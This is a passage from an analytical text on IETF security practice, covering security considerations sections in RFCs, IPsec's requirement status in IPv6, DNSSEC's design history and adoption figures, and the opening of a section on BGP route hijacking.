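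These rules only require authors to disclose security problems. Rescorla and Korver write that a protocol need not be immune to every attack, so an author could list attacks that succeed and still follow the guidelines. Pressure to fix the problems comes from the steering group, which reads the section before it approves a standard. According to a note in the guidelines, the group will generally not approve a standards-track protocol without strong authentication. USENIX's *Security*, a conference slide from 2002, says that the steering group "will not knowingly approve an insecure protocol" and that any protocol that sends passwords unencrypted is insecure by definition.

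Disclosure has little effect on a protocol that everybody already uses. The original specification for SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, had no security section, so Rescorla and Korver wrote one as an example. They concede that mail servers can't realistically reject senders who don't authenticate, since the vast majority don't. Reading the section would help people understand the problem, but it wouldn't change how many senders authenticate.

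### Measuring what authors wrote

Whitaker and colleagues tested whether the mandate and the guidelines changed the text of RFCs. They divided 8,437 documents published between 1969 and August 2018 into three periods, with breaks at October 1993 and July 2003, and compared each period with the next on six measures.

Three of the measures concern the security section: whether an RFC has one, how many words it contains, and how many of ten topics from the 2003 guidelines it covers, judged by keywords. The other three depend on a program that classified each paragraph of every RFC by whether a security expert would say it alerts the reader to a possible security problem. They are the number of words in security paragraphs anywhere in the RFC, the share of that material found in the security section ("compartmentalization"), and the share of the security section that is about security ("density").

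| Measure (average) | Before the mandate | Between mandate and guidelines | After the guidelines | Effect of mandate (d) | Effect of guidelines (d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| Words in the section | 39 | 170 | 324 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Share of ten topics covered | 0.9% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Security words in the whole RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
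| Compartmentalization | 24% | 29% | 33% | not significant | 0.15 |
| Density | 88% | 85% | 83% | not significant | 0.11 |

The letter d stands for Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among the documents. The study uses a scale on which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large and 1.2 very large. By that scale the mandate had a very large effect on whether authors included a section and a medium one on how long it was and how much it covered. All the effects of the guidelines fall below medium, although Whitaker and colleagues call two of them medium in their text. (They ran three tests on each measure and therefore required a p-value below 0.0033. The two results marked as not significant had values of 0.006 and 0.016.)

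Surprisingly, one vague sentence seems to have had more effect than 43 pages of advice. Whitaker and colleagues describe the mandate as "effectively enforced", which may be why. An editor can quickly see whether a section is missing, but needs time and expertise to judge its quality. The IETF also moved the check earlier. Its *Checklist for Internet-Drafts (IDs) submitted for RFC publication* (2008) lists the security section among the parts that every draft must have, so authors couldn't leave it until the document was finished.

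The averages after 2003 are less impressive than the growth. Coverage of 13% means that sections mention an average of 1.3 of the ten topics in the guidelines. Some RFCs need little discussion of security, and keyword matching is crude. For example, one revision of the SMTP standard has a 1,256-word section that matched only one topic. Even so, few authors can have worked through the whole list. A few very long sections also pull up the average length, and about half of all security sections are shorter than 115 words.

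The three measures that depend on the sorting program are less reliable. When Whitaker and colleagues checked it against hand-labelled paragraphs, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for a program that always answered "no", because 793 of the 1,014 usable paragraphs had nothing to do with security. It found 56% of the security paragraphs, and 41% of the paragraphs it picked out were not about security. Its training examples of security writing also came mainly from security sections, most of which date from after the mandate. It may therefore be worse at recognising how people discussed security in 1975, which would make the growth look steeper than it was.

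### From first draft to last

The study also followed 33,706 drafts on their way to publication, using 125,946 versions. About half start with little security text and still have little at the end. In the other half, the security text grows as the draft nears completion, with much of the increase in the final versions.

Late growth could mean that authors design the protocol first and add the security discussion only when they realise reviewers will want one. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that some may be meeting the IETF's expectations at the last minute, perhaps with filler, but they don't accuse anyone of neglect, because nobody can discuss the security of a feature that the group hasn't designed yet. Word counts can't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to read successive drafts and check whether the protocol changed when the security text did.

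Drafts that became RFCs had longer security sections at every stage than drafts that didn't. This might be because the steering group rewards good security sections, but the study's explanation, that successful drafts are more fully developed in general, is at least as likely.

### Sixteen years of the same words

If authors think hard about security, what they write about should change as attacks change. *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020) describes scripts that extracted the security sections from RFCs from 2003 to 2019 and counted the words in each year, to see whether authors changed their wording after major security incidents. The counts showed no significant rewording over the period.

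In 2004 the most frequent words, after "security", were "may", "key", "authentication" and "object". In 2019 they were "server", "data", "message" and "may". "Attack", "message" and "information" were in the top ten in all four years that McFadden and Mills list.

Mills and McFadden (2020) also report in *Analyzing Security Considerations* that MAY was always the most frequent of the capitalised requirement words, usually followed by MUST, while SHOULD hardly ever reached the top 100. In their slides, they leave open whether this pattern is an accident. The pattern does not prove that the IETF treats protections as optional, because MAY has its special meaning only in capitals and the published lists give every word in lower case. The count probably includes ordinary uses such as "an attacker may guess the key", which are common in security sections.

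The method could also have missed real changes. The scripts ignored the word "tl", which looks like "TLS" after a program removed the S as if it were a plural. If so, the counts would not show the spread of TLS, the Internet's main encryption protocol. They could also miss discussion of a new kind of attack if authors described it in existing terms. The specialised term "xmpp-grid" made the top ten for 2019, which suggests that a single long document can shift a whole year's list.

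The result doesn't contradict Whitaker and colleagues, who compared the years before and after 2003, because McFadden and Mills looked only at the later period. Authors could have started writing longer sections after the guidelines came out and then kept writing the same sort for 16 years.

### Why the counts can't settle the matter

A before-and-after comparison can make a rule seem to have caused an increase that would have happened anyway. Suppose the amount of security text in an average RFC starts at 100 words and grows by ten words a year, for reasons unrelated to any rule. The average is 145 words over the first ten years and 245 over the next ten. A rule issued at the start of the eleventh year would seem to have raised the average by 69%, even though it had no effect.

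Whitaker and colleagues' data show this kind of steady growth. The correlation between the year and the number of security words in an RFC is 0.93, where 1 would mean that the number rose every year. The study has no control group, such as a similar body without a mandate, to show how much would have changed anyway. It also doesn't adjust for the length of RFCs, so the number of security words would have risen if RFCs simply got longer.

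Most of the growth after the mandate was outside the security section, which the mandate didn't cover. RFCs gained an average of 633 security words, and the section can account for only about 150 of them. Whitaker and colleagues take the rest as a welcome side effect of the mandate. That is possible, since an author who has to write the section may discover a problem and deal with it in the body. But the same growth would be expected if engineers in the 1990s were becoming more worried about security for other reasons. The effect of the guidelines is just as hard to isolate, because the IETF had adopted its policy on building in security only 11 months earlier.

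In 2019 Whitaker and colleagues knew of no other standards organisation with a comparable rule, and they recommended one for the bodies that standardise mobile networks and Wi-Fi, among others. They mention that researchers analysing the login protocol for 5G phones had to read hundreds of pages just to work out its security goals. Some of the contrast has since disappeared. Sporny (2026) describes a plan to meet a requirement at the World Wide Web Consortium, which standardises web technology, by giving new specifications security sections that refer to a threat model.

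Even a perfect study of the text wouldn't show whether better sections lead to safer products, because a good section doesn't protect anybody by itself. To find out, researchers would need rates of design flaws, programming errors and bad configurations for each standard. Whitaker and colleagues think this would be very difficult, if not impossible, partly because software quality varies so much for reasons unrelated to the standard.

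They do give one case where a section failed. RFC 8342, from 2018, describes how network devices should store their configuration. In its 115-word security section, which the rule required, the authors wrote that the design had no security impact. Other researchers then found that this was wrong, because the standard didn't specify who should clear out expired entries and an attacker could use this to overload the system. Most of the document's scores were close to average, so the six measures would not have singled it out.

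### Still the 2003 guidelines

The IETF had not replaced Rescorla and Korver's RFC 3552 by early October 2026. The RFC Editor's copy was marked "updated", which means that it remained in force with amendments. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) names two amendments. RFC 8996 retires old versions of TLS. RFC 9416 deals with the numbers that protocols assign to packets and connections, which attackers can exploit if they are predictable. IETF's *BCP 72* lists RFC 9416 alongside RFC 3552 as the current guidance. Neither amendment rewrites RFC 3552's threat model or its list of attacks.

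Several people have tried to do more. A 2015 workshop report suggested that the IETF might be ready to start on an update. Nir and Westerlund (2016) began a full revision, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, but it expired after its first version. The IETF's *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread [sic] model* (2020–21) proposed dropping the assumption that the computers at both ends are sound. Encrypting the traffic between those computers is no help if the threat is a compromised machine or the company at the other end of the connection. That draft also expired. Messages from 31 August to 10 October in the archive of the security area's mailing list (IETF, 2026) include a long argument about revising the guidance on random numbers, but no thread about revising RFC 3552.

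The lack of a revision matters because the list of attacks is out of date. Whitaker and colleagues noted that it omits side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from effects such as timing, and attacks that make innocent servers flood a victim with traffic. RFC 6973 gives guidance on privacy, but authors don't have to include a privacy section, as they must for security.

Small amendments also struggle to get a working group. According to the area director's write-up in the IETF's records, RFC 9416 was too small to justify one, so an area director sponsored it. A full revision would be large enough for a group, but someone would have to want to do it. The people who would gain most are future readers of other people's RFCs, so a revision has the same incentive problem as many protections.

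The IETF is now trying to do for operations what Postel did for security in 1993, when he could impose a similar duty as editor with one sentence. A draft described in a December notice (IETF, 2025) would require new IETF RFCs to include an "Operational Considerations" section on what it takes to run the protocol. In January, Eggert (2026) judged the draft "not ready" in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-01*, and on the same day Richard Barnes appealed against the working group's decision to adopt it. Barnes argued that the group had no authority to impose a requirement on the whole IETF, according to the area director's reply, quoted by Toerless (2026). The group was still revising the draft in September, when *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Pignataro and Chen, 2026) described adding such considerations later as "suboptimal".

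### A duty to build, with permission to switch off

The second duty began with an argument about weak encryption. In the 1990s, United States export rules allowed companies to sell some encryption abroad only if it was weak enough to break. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, the steering group asked participants whether IETF standards should support this weaker encryption. The overwhelming consensus was that the standards should use the best security available, regardless of national policies. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (RFC 3365), calls this the Danvers Doctrine and writes that the IETF later extended it to mean that all its protocols should operate securely. RFC 3365 made the doctrine official policy, and RFC Editor's *BCP 61* still listed the document as current in August 2026.

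Participants had often argued that a protocol didn't need security because people would use it only on protected networks. Schiller answers that nobody can predict where a protocol will be used. Applications written for a company's own network have a history of ending up on the open Internet, and once the designers notice, "it is too late". Because he accepts that adding security later is too hard, he concludes that software must include it before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

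He does not require anyone to use it. One of his headings reads "MUST is for Implementors", and he distinguishes features that are mandatory to implement from those that are mandatory to use. Some networks really are closed, and encryption can slow a system down, so operators should be free to switch the protection off. But they can switch it on only if the software includes it. Requiring all implementers to include the same feature also ensures that programs from different developers have at least one protection in common.

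The duty covers more than secrecy. Schiller gives the example of a system that opens and closes heating vents in a building. It matters little whether an outsider can read the commands, but an outsider who could forge them would control the temperature. The protocol must therefore check who sent each command and whether anyone altered it on the way, but it need not encrypt the contents.

The rule also lowers the adoption threshold, because it removes part of the cost. Take the earlier example of a network that pays 60 to adopt and waits for 30 others. Suppose 40 of the 60 pays for software with the protection and 20 pays for setting it up. If every product already includes the protection, the network pays only the 20, and its threshold falls from 30 other adopters to 10. This is a big improvement, but if nobody has adopted yet, the network still waits. (The software isn't free either. Vendors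 pay for it, including those whose customers will never use it.)

The rule works best when the operator is also the person an attack would harm. The owner of the heated building has a strong reason to turn authentication on. A company that carries other people's messages has less reason, because a stolen message mostly harms the sender and the recipient. Schiller uses "end user" loosely to include an enterprise that deploys a technology, which hides the difference between the operator and the people an attack would harm. An employee or customer may never find out that the enterprise made the choice for them. Designers can remove the choice, as they later did with QUIC, a web transport protocol that always encrypts, but RFC 3365 doesn't call for this.

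### IPsec in IPv6

The IETF had already tried a requirement of this kind on a large scale with IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol it designed in the 1990s to replace the existing one, which was running out of addresses. Almost nobody was using IPv6 yet, so there was nothing to retrofit. The designers made IPsec part of a full implementation so that every IPv6 device could encrypt and authenticate its traffic. RFC 4294, a 2006 summary of what an IPv6 device must support, kept this as a MUST.

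In December 2011 the IETF lowered it to a SHOULD. Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten (2011), in *IPv6 Node Requirements*, made the change in RFC 6434, which replaced the 2006 summary. They give several reasons:

- **Other protections had become common.** TLS and SSH protected many of the same connections, no single technology suited every purpose, and IPsec was unlikely to displace the rest.
- **Security depends on more than the protocol.** It also takes a workable way to distribute keys, manage certificates and run the whole system, and one badly chosen part can undermine the others.
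- **Some devices had no good use for it.** A sensor may have too little memory or processing power for all of IPsec, and a device that runs a single application may need only that application's own protection.

A gap in the old rule helps to explain the second reason. IPv6 required IPsec but only recommended IKE, the protocol that lets two computers agree on keys automatically, so a device could meet the requirement with keys that somebody typed in by hand. This is manageable for two routers in the same company, but 1,000 computers that each shared a separate key with every other one would need 499,500 keys. The new rule recommends IPsec rather than requiring it, but it covers more, because the version of IPsec it recommends includes automatic key management.

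Engineers disagreed about how much the IPsec requirement achieved. Many IPv6 devices shipped without IPsec for years while it was compulsory, and some participants in the discussions before the change doubted that MUST or SHOULD would affect what vendors built. On a network operators' mailing list, Beckman (2015) maintained that a device without IPsec wasn't really IPv6. Sander (2015) replied by quoting the sentence in RFC 6434 that had removed the requirement almost four years earlier. Beckman accepted the correction but added that plenty of products from before 2011 had included IPsec, that the vast majority of IPv6 devices on the Internet now had it, and that performance was no longer a problem. He gave no figures. Another participant pointed out that memory was still a problem for very small devices. Both could be right if ordinary computers had IPsec and small, cheap devices didn't.

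IPsec in IPv6 is one of the few protections that the IETF made compulsory to implement from the start, so it is a useful test of the argument that the process delays protections. The designers added it when doing so should have been easiest, yet it did not become the normal way to secure IPv6 traffic. Omission can't explain that result, and a better explanation is that the rule covered only the software and did nothing about keys, which were a large part of why IPsec was hard to use between strangers.

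The change in 2011 is more awkward for the IETF's defenders. Some vendors ignored the MUST with little consequence, and the IETF eventually changed the text to fit what they were building, roughly as critics would expect of a body that respects running code. But the loss was probably small, because operators who wanted IPsec could still buy it and much of the traffic it would have protected could use TLS instead. Schiller's broader policy, which lets designers pick a mechanism that suits their protocol, also stayed in place.

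The next edition of *IPv6 Node Requirements*, drafted by Chown, Loughney and Winters (2017) and published as RFC 8504, keeps the weaker SHOULD. The two earlier editions were informational, but this one is a Best Current Practice, so the recommendation now has a higher formal status than it had in the 2006 summary.

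## DNSSEC: signed answers to domain name lookups

The IETF has worked on DNSSEC, a remedy for forged domain name answers, since the early 1990s and has standardised it three times. Yet by 2025 only about 7% of domains used it.

### How a forged answer works

When someone types www.foo.com into a browser, the computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and usually belongs to their Internet provider. The resolver asks one of the root servers at the top of the domain name system, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for foo.com, which supply the address. The resolver sends the address to the computer and keeps a copy for a period set by the domain's owner, so that it can answer later requests for the same name without repeating the lookup.

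In the original design, nothing in these messages proves where they came from. A resolver accepts the first answer that matches its question and carries the 16-bit number it picked for that query. An attacker who can see the query can copy the number, while one who can't has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing it with each forged answer. If the resolver accepts a forgery, it stores the false address and gives it to every customer who asks until the copy expires. Engineers call this cache poisoning. Altered answers are common, and APNIC's *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) mentions state censorship as one of the reasons.

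### How signatures expose the forgery

Under DNSSEC, each zone (a part of the name system with a single administrator, such as .com or foo.com) signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The resolver then needs a way to get from a key it trusts to one it has never seen. Yang, Osterweil and colleagues, in *Deploying Cryptography in Internet-Scale Systems*, describe the chain, which for www.foo.com works like this:

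1. The resolver starts with the root zone's public key, which it already holds.
2. A root server sends a fingerprint of .com's public key, signed with the root's private key. The resolver checks the signature.
3. The resolver fetches .com's public key and checks that it matches the fingerprint.
4. A .com server sends a signed fingerprint of foo.com's key, and the resolver makes the same checks.
5. A foo.com server sends the address of www.foo.com with a signature, which the resolver checks with foo.com's key.

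An attacker can still send a false address, but can't sign it without foo.com's private key. The resolver discards the forgery and, if it finds no valid answer, reports an error.

The fingerprint is in a Delegation Signer (DS) record, which also stops an attacker from stripping the signatures off. When .com has a DS record for foo.com, the resolver expects signatures from foo.com and rejects an answer without one. If foo.com doesn't sign, *Delegation Signer (DS) Resource Record (RR)* (Gudmundsson, 2003) requires .com's servers to send signed proof that no DS record exists.

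DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the operators of the domain and of every zone above it sign their records, and the user's resolver checks the signatures. A bank that signs its records doesn't protect customers whose providers ignore signatures. The user's device rarely checks signatures itself, so an attacker between the device and the resolver can still change the answer after the resolver has checked it, unless the two encrypt their traffic.

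### Two standards that failed in operation

Steven Bellovin discovered the flaw in 1990, when the domain name system was already in wide use. According to the Internet Society's *Timeline*, his report stayed secret until 1995 while work began on a more secure system. The IETF's first draft appeared in February 1994 and its first standard, RFC 2065, in January 1997. "And then nothing happened," Geoff Huston writes in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024). The IETF published a corrected version, RFC 2535, in 1999, and programmers built support for it into BIND 9, a widely used name server. Deployment still stalled, and experiments in 2001 showed why.

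In both standards, each zone kept its own public key together with its parent's signature on that key. Whenever .com changed its key, it would have had to send a new signature to each of the tens of millions of zones below it. A child zone that changed its key had to send the new key to its parent and wait for a signature.

Gudmundsson reports that in 10–30% of cases, parent and child domains already held different lists of the servers responsible for the child. That seldom matters in ordinary DNS, because a lookup works as long as the parent lists one correct server. With DNSSEC, a mismatch between keys can make the whole domain unreachable for anyone whose resolver checks signatures. RFC 2535 also required the parent to store a signed placeholder for every child that did not use DNSSEC, so .com would have needed millions of extra records.

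The DS record solved these problems by moving the fingerprint to the parent. When .com changes its key, it re-signs its own records without contacting anyone. A child can also use two keys. One signs only the child's keys, and the parent holds its fingerprint. The other signs the data and can be changed without involving the parent. Yang and colleagues cite advice to change the data key monthly and the other yearly. The new design was cryptographically no stronger than the old one and needed one more signature check for each zone's keys, but large zones could run it.

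The change was also incompatible with the software people had just written. Gudmundsson says it "requires a flag day for DNSSEC". The IETF rewrote the whole specification, the Dutch group NLnet Labs tested it in an experimental registry, and the IETF published RFCs 4033 to 4035 in March 2005. According to the Internet Society, RFC 4033, which came eight years after the first DNSSEC standard, was the first document to set out the requirements for DNS security.

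### Listed zones, the Kaminsky attack and the signed root

Some registries objected to the 2005 version because it let anyone list all the names in a zone, which was the result of a decision from the 1990s. Edward Lewis, one of DNSSEC's original designers, explains in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that the designers did not trust servers on the network to hold private keys, so administrators were supposed to sign everything in advance on a separate machine and carry the results across on a disk.

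Signing answers in advance works for names that exist, but nobody can sign a separate "no such name" answer for every name someone might ask about. A single denial covering all names would be unsafe, because an attacker could record it and replay it in response to a query for a real name. So the designers had each zone sort its names and sign the gaps between them. If foo.com contains host and nameserver with nothing in between, a signed record of that gap proves that mailserver doesn't exist. But the record also reveals that host and nameserver do exist, and anyone who asks about one gap after another can collect every name in the zone.

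A list like that is useful to spammers and to people who want to look up registrants' details. According to *NSEC5*, .de and .uk needed protection against listing to comply with European data protection law. In March 2008 the IETF published a variant called NSEC3. *RFC 5155 NSEC3* (Laurie, 2008) says the listing problem raises "undesired policy issues". NSEC3 scrambles each name with a one-way function before sorting, so the gaps reveal only scrambled names. An attacker can still scramble likely guesses and compare them with those names, so listing a zone became harder but not impossible.

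Later that year the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how easy cache poisoning was. Until then, a forger who lost the race to answer a query usually had to wait for the stored answer to expire before trying again. Kaminsky asked the resolver for invented names such as 1.foo.com and 2.foo.com. Each name starts a new race, and a single win can redirect all of foo.com. Software makers responded by making resolvers also vary the port number they send from, which raised the number of combinations from 65,536 to billions. Roy Arends of ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, points out in CircleID's *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC* that this doesn't stop an attacker who can see the query. He says the attack drove people to deploy DNSSEC soon. The root zone began to carry signatures in July 2010, twenty years after Bellovin's discovery.

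### Whether running code held it back

A demand for running code does not seem to have delayed DNSSEC. The IETF approved RFC 2065 and RFC 2535 before anyone had operated the system on a large scale, and people discovered the worst fault only when they tried to do so.

Lewis's team built an early prototype of DNSSEC, and he recalls that the first signing program needed tricks to cope with the size of .com. But a prototype reveals little about the difficulty of exchanging keys between parent and child zones if the same few people run both. The steering group had the power to ask for a trial between separately run zones, which would probably have exposed the problem years earlier. That would have been a stricter demand for running code than the IETF usually makes, and it would have helped DNSSEC.

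For five years the developers held trial workshops for DNS server operators, which shaped the 2005 design. Lewis thinks these workshops left the designers overconfident because the participants were unusually skilled. Many could program and had experience designing protocols, so they could work around difficulties that would defeat an ordinary administrator.

Frequent redesign also had drawbacks. Arends remembers people saying in 2004, "Stop changing the protocol. Let's just deploy it." By 2008 Paul Vixie, a prominent DNS engineer, was calling DNSSEC "a colossal flop, but not a mistake", but still asking operators to adopt it.

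DNSSEC gives better support to the claim that protections are expensive to add late. The original DNS was built for speed, with answers of up to 512 bytes in a single packet. Signatures make answers longer, and if they grow too large the network may break them into fragments or the resolver may have to ask again over a slower connection. Caches cause a subtler problem. Normally each resolver's copy of a record expires at a different moment, but a signature expires everywhere at once. If a resolver receives λ queries a minute for a name and keeps the answer for T minutes, it asks the domain's own server λ/(1 + λT) times a minute on average. When the signature expires, that rate jumps to λ, an increase by a factor of

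1 + λT

With one query a minute and a copy that lasts a day, the factor is 1,441. (Yang and colleagues, who derived the formula, give 1,380, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Operators can mostly avoid the surge by replacing signatures early, but that adds another task they have to get right.

The delay also let a competitor become established. Netscape released an encryption system for web connections in 1995, which later developed into TLS. In 2012 the IETF standardised DANE, which lets a domain owner publish a TLS key in a signed DNS record instead of relying on a certificate company. Huston thinks DANE might have won if somebody had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By the time it was ready, browsers and websites were too committed to certificates to switch.

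### How many lookups DNSSEC protects

In 2025, DNSSEC checking was at 36% of its potential and 7% of domains had a secure link to their parent, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The 36% is roughly the share of users whose resolvers check signatures. If these users looked up signed names as often as everyone else, and signed names were as popular as unsigned ones, about 2.5% of lookups would be protected (0.36 × 0.07).

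Both assumptions are doubtful. Lookups are concentrated on a few popular names, most of which are unsigned. If seven of 100 domains are signed, and one unsigned domain receives half of all lookups while the other 99 share the rest equally, only 3.5% of lookups go to signed names, and the protected share falls to 1.3%.

Huston (2023), in *Measuring the Use of DNSSEC*, found that just under 3% of the queries reaching Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names. The unsigned names included google.com, amazon.com, microsoft.com and apple.com. About 30% of users had resolvers that checked signatures, so he estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1% of queries.

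That estimate still assumes that checking and signing are unrelated, but in some countries they go together. Suppose users in two countries of equal size look up only their own country's domains. In the first country, 60% of lookups are for signed names and 60% of users have a resolver that checks signatures. In the second, no names are signed and no resolvers check. Multiplying the overall averages of 30% and 30% gives 9%, but the true protected share is 18%, because 36% of lookups are protected in the first country and none in the second.

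In the Netherlands, both signing domains and checking signatures are common. SIDN, the registry for .nl, reports in *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* that 62% of .nl domains are signed, compared with about 5% of .com domains, and that nearly 60% of the queries it receives come from resolvers that check signatures.

| Signed | Checked | Product |
|---|---|---:|
| 7% of domains (2025) | 36% of users | 2.5% |
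| Just under 3% of lookups (2023) | 30% of users | 0.9% |
| 62% of .nl domains | Nearly 60% of queries to .nl | 37% |

Huston attributes the high Dutch rate to incentives that included payments for signing. Droz (2024) reports that signing also rose dramatically in Switzerland after the registry gave a discount to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. A registrar that also hosts its customers' DNS can sign thousands of domains at once, so even a small discount on each is worth having. The discount is the subsidy from the threshold model, applied to the companies best placed to act. However, it rewards only signing, and some of the signed domains may get hardly any visitors.

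Checking spreads differently, because one large provider can turn it on for millions of customers who have never heard of DNSSEC. Huston attributes about half of the 30% to the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare.

### What the figure of 0.57% measures

A much lower figure has circulated since October. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) used data from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service, to report that 9.90% of queries to the company's resolver in the third quarter were for signed domains, but only 0.573% were "validated end to end".

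That wording misstates the measure. Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues explain in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights on Cloudflare* that Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures by default. It should therefore have checked nearly all of the 9.90%. Cloudflare Radar defines "end-to-end security" as the share of queries for which the domain has DNSSEC and the client either used encryption or signalled that it understands DNSSEC. So the 0.573% measures how often the answer was also safe between the resolver and the client.

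Even with that definition, the number is surprisingly low. According to TechnologyChecker, 12.88% of all queries are encrypted. If the clients that send them looked up signed names as often as other clients do, at least 12.88% × 9.90%, or about 1.3%, of all queries would qualify. Either these clients look up signed names much less often, or Cloudflare counts more narrowly than its one-line definition suggests.

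The 9.90% is more than three times Huston's figure from the same resolver, but the two analyses may classify queries differently, so use may not have tripled. The monthly share jumped from 8.23% in July to 11.80% in August, then fell to 10.36% in September. TechnologyChecker suspects that most of the August rise came from a change in how Cloudflare sorts answers. Multiplying 9.90% by the 36% of users with checking resolvers gives 3.6% of lookups, which is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

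### The case for giving up

In a 2024 article, Huston asked whether it was time to drop DNSSEC, and admitted he was being provocative. His argument is mainly economic. The zones above a domain have to sign, DNS servers have to store and send more data, and resolvers have to do more work, but most of the organisations that have to do this get little direct benefit from it.

The program that would benefit from a signed answer usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signature, so it has to verify the website itself through TLS. Once it has done so, it hardly matters whether the address came from a forged answer. TLS slightly delays connections for the website and its visitors, who get the benefit themselves. Huston concludes that DNSSEC as it now works is "too complex, too fragile, and just too slow" for most services. But he is uneasy about abandoning the goal, and he suggests ways to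 redesign DNSSEC, including having specialist companies sign answers as they send them.

DNSSEC is fragile because a mistake in a signature makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, while a mistake in an ordinary DNS record may go unnoticed. On 5 May 2026 the German registry published broken signatures for .de, and millions of domains became unreachable, according to Cloudflare Radar's *DNS query volume from AS3375*. To those users, a registry's error looks the same as a successful attack. Arends objects that critics list DNSSEC failures but leave out the many DNS failures unrelated to DNSSEC, including some that took whole countries offline for days.

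The Internet Society published Lewis's reply in July 2024. He calls it "undeniably true" that economics are against DNSSEC, so his reply adds to Huston's case more than it rebuts it. He also thinks the design rests on assumptions that no longer hold. The designers expected individual domain owners to sign first and the root last, but more than 90% of top-level domains are signed and fewer than 10% of the names below them are. Some operators now keep keys on their servers and sign answers on demand, which the rule about keeping keys offline was meant to prevent. Lewis wants the IETF to treat low adoption as criticism of its work and to find out why operators who know DNSSEC well have decided against it.

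SIDN disagrees with Huston more directly. It argues that any serious use of public-key cryptography is about as complex as DNSSEC, and that .nl shows DNSSEC can run on a large scale without trouble. Its best argument is that TLS itself depends on DNS answers. Before a certificate company issues a certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain, typically by looking for a token in the DNS or on the website. An attacker who can forge the DNS answers used in that check can obtain a genuine certificate for somebody else's domain, and TLS clients will then accept the attacker's server as the real one.

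This weakens Huston's claim that applications can protect themselves, but it doesn't restore the case for universal checking. A few dozen certificate companies could close much of the gap for domains that sign by checking their signatures, without any change by ordinary users' providers. In January 2026 Arends described ballots among browser makers and certificate companies that aimed to make DNSSEC checks compulsory for the certificate companies. Domain owners would then have a more direct reason to sign, because the benefit would no longer depend on whether their visitors' providers check signatures.

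### Automation and the wait for ICANN

Signing a zone has become much easier, but the owner still has to get the DS record to the parent. That often means copying a string of characters into a registrar's web form, and doing it again whenever the key changes. Four RFCs describe how to do this without people:

- **RFC 7344 handles changes.** The domain publishes the DS record it wants in its own zone, signed with its existing key. The parent checks the signature and updates its copy.
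- **RFC 9615 handles the first DS record**, when the parent has no earlier key to check against. The company that runs the domain's DNS vouches for the new key through another domain that already has a working chain of signatures.
- **RFC 9859 lets the domain notify the parent** that a change is waiting, so that the parent needn't scan millions of domains to find it.
- **RFC 10026 gives registries common rules** for using the other three.

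Registries for several country domains, including .ch, .cz and .se, already automate DS records, but they differ in details, which confuses people who own names under several of them. *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen, RFC 10026, July 2026) settles most of these differences. The parent must check that all of the domain's servers request the same change and that signatures would still work afterwards, and must cancel the update otherwise. It should also tell resolvers to keep a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that the owner can quickly undo a faulty change instead of waiting for old copies to expire across the Internet.

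Generic domains such as .com and .org can't follow yet. Their registries need ICANN's approval for this kind of technical change, because ICANN is responsible for making generic domains work consistently with one another. ICANN's security committee had listed questions that needed answers first, and the IETF wrote RFC 10026 partly in response. The generic registries were still waiting in August 2026, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*. The caution is understandable, since .com alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of all domains, and a mistake there would affect far more names than one in a small country's registry. But in 2019 ICANN itself called for DNSSEC on every domain.

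Approval would make signing easier for owners who want to sign but find it too troublesome. It would have less effect on owners who see no benefit, and the largest companies already seem to have the skill. In the CircleID article, Ramil Mastiyev checked 905 domains and found that 33.8% of government domains outside the American mandate were signed, compared with only 20.4% of the biggest cloud companies' domains. Google and Microsoft have set up signed names for receiving email but left their main domains unsigned.

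## Routing security: BGPsec, origin validation and ASPA

A correct domain name lookup is of little use if the traffic then goes to the wrong network. About 88,000 separately run networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which has no way to check whether an announced route is true. The IETF has designed three defences. Route origin validation is a standard whose use is spreading, BGPsec is a standard that almost nobody uses, and ASPA is in use although it was still a draft in August 2026.

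### How a false announcement diverts traffic

Suppose there are six networks. Network 1 belongs to a bank and buys Internet service from network 2, which buys it from network 3. Networks 3 and 4 are large carriers that exchange traffic without paying each other (engineers call them peers). Network 4 sells service to network 5, where many of the bank's customers are, and to network 6, which an attacker controls.

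The bank holds the address block 1.2.0.0/16. The "/16" means that all addresses in the block share their first 16 bits, which leaves 65,536 possible addresses. Network 1 announces the block to network 2 with the path "1". Each network adds its own number to the front before passing the announcement on, so network 4 receives "3 2 1" and network 5 receives "4 3 2 1". Traffic to the bank follows the path each network received, from left to right.

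A network that receives several routes to the same address block usually prefers one through a customer, who pays for the traffic, then one through a peer, and finally one through a provider it has to pay. Among routes of the same kind, it takes the shortest.

Now network 6 announces the bank's block as its own, with the path "6". Network 4 prefers this route because network 6 is its customer, and passes it on to network 5. Traffic from network 5 to the bank then goes to the attacker, who can read it or pose as the bank. Network 3 keeps the true route through its own customer, network 2, so the attack only partly succeeds.

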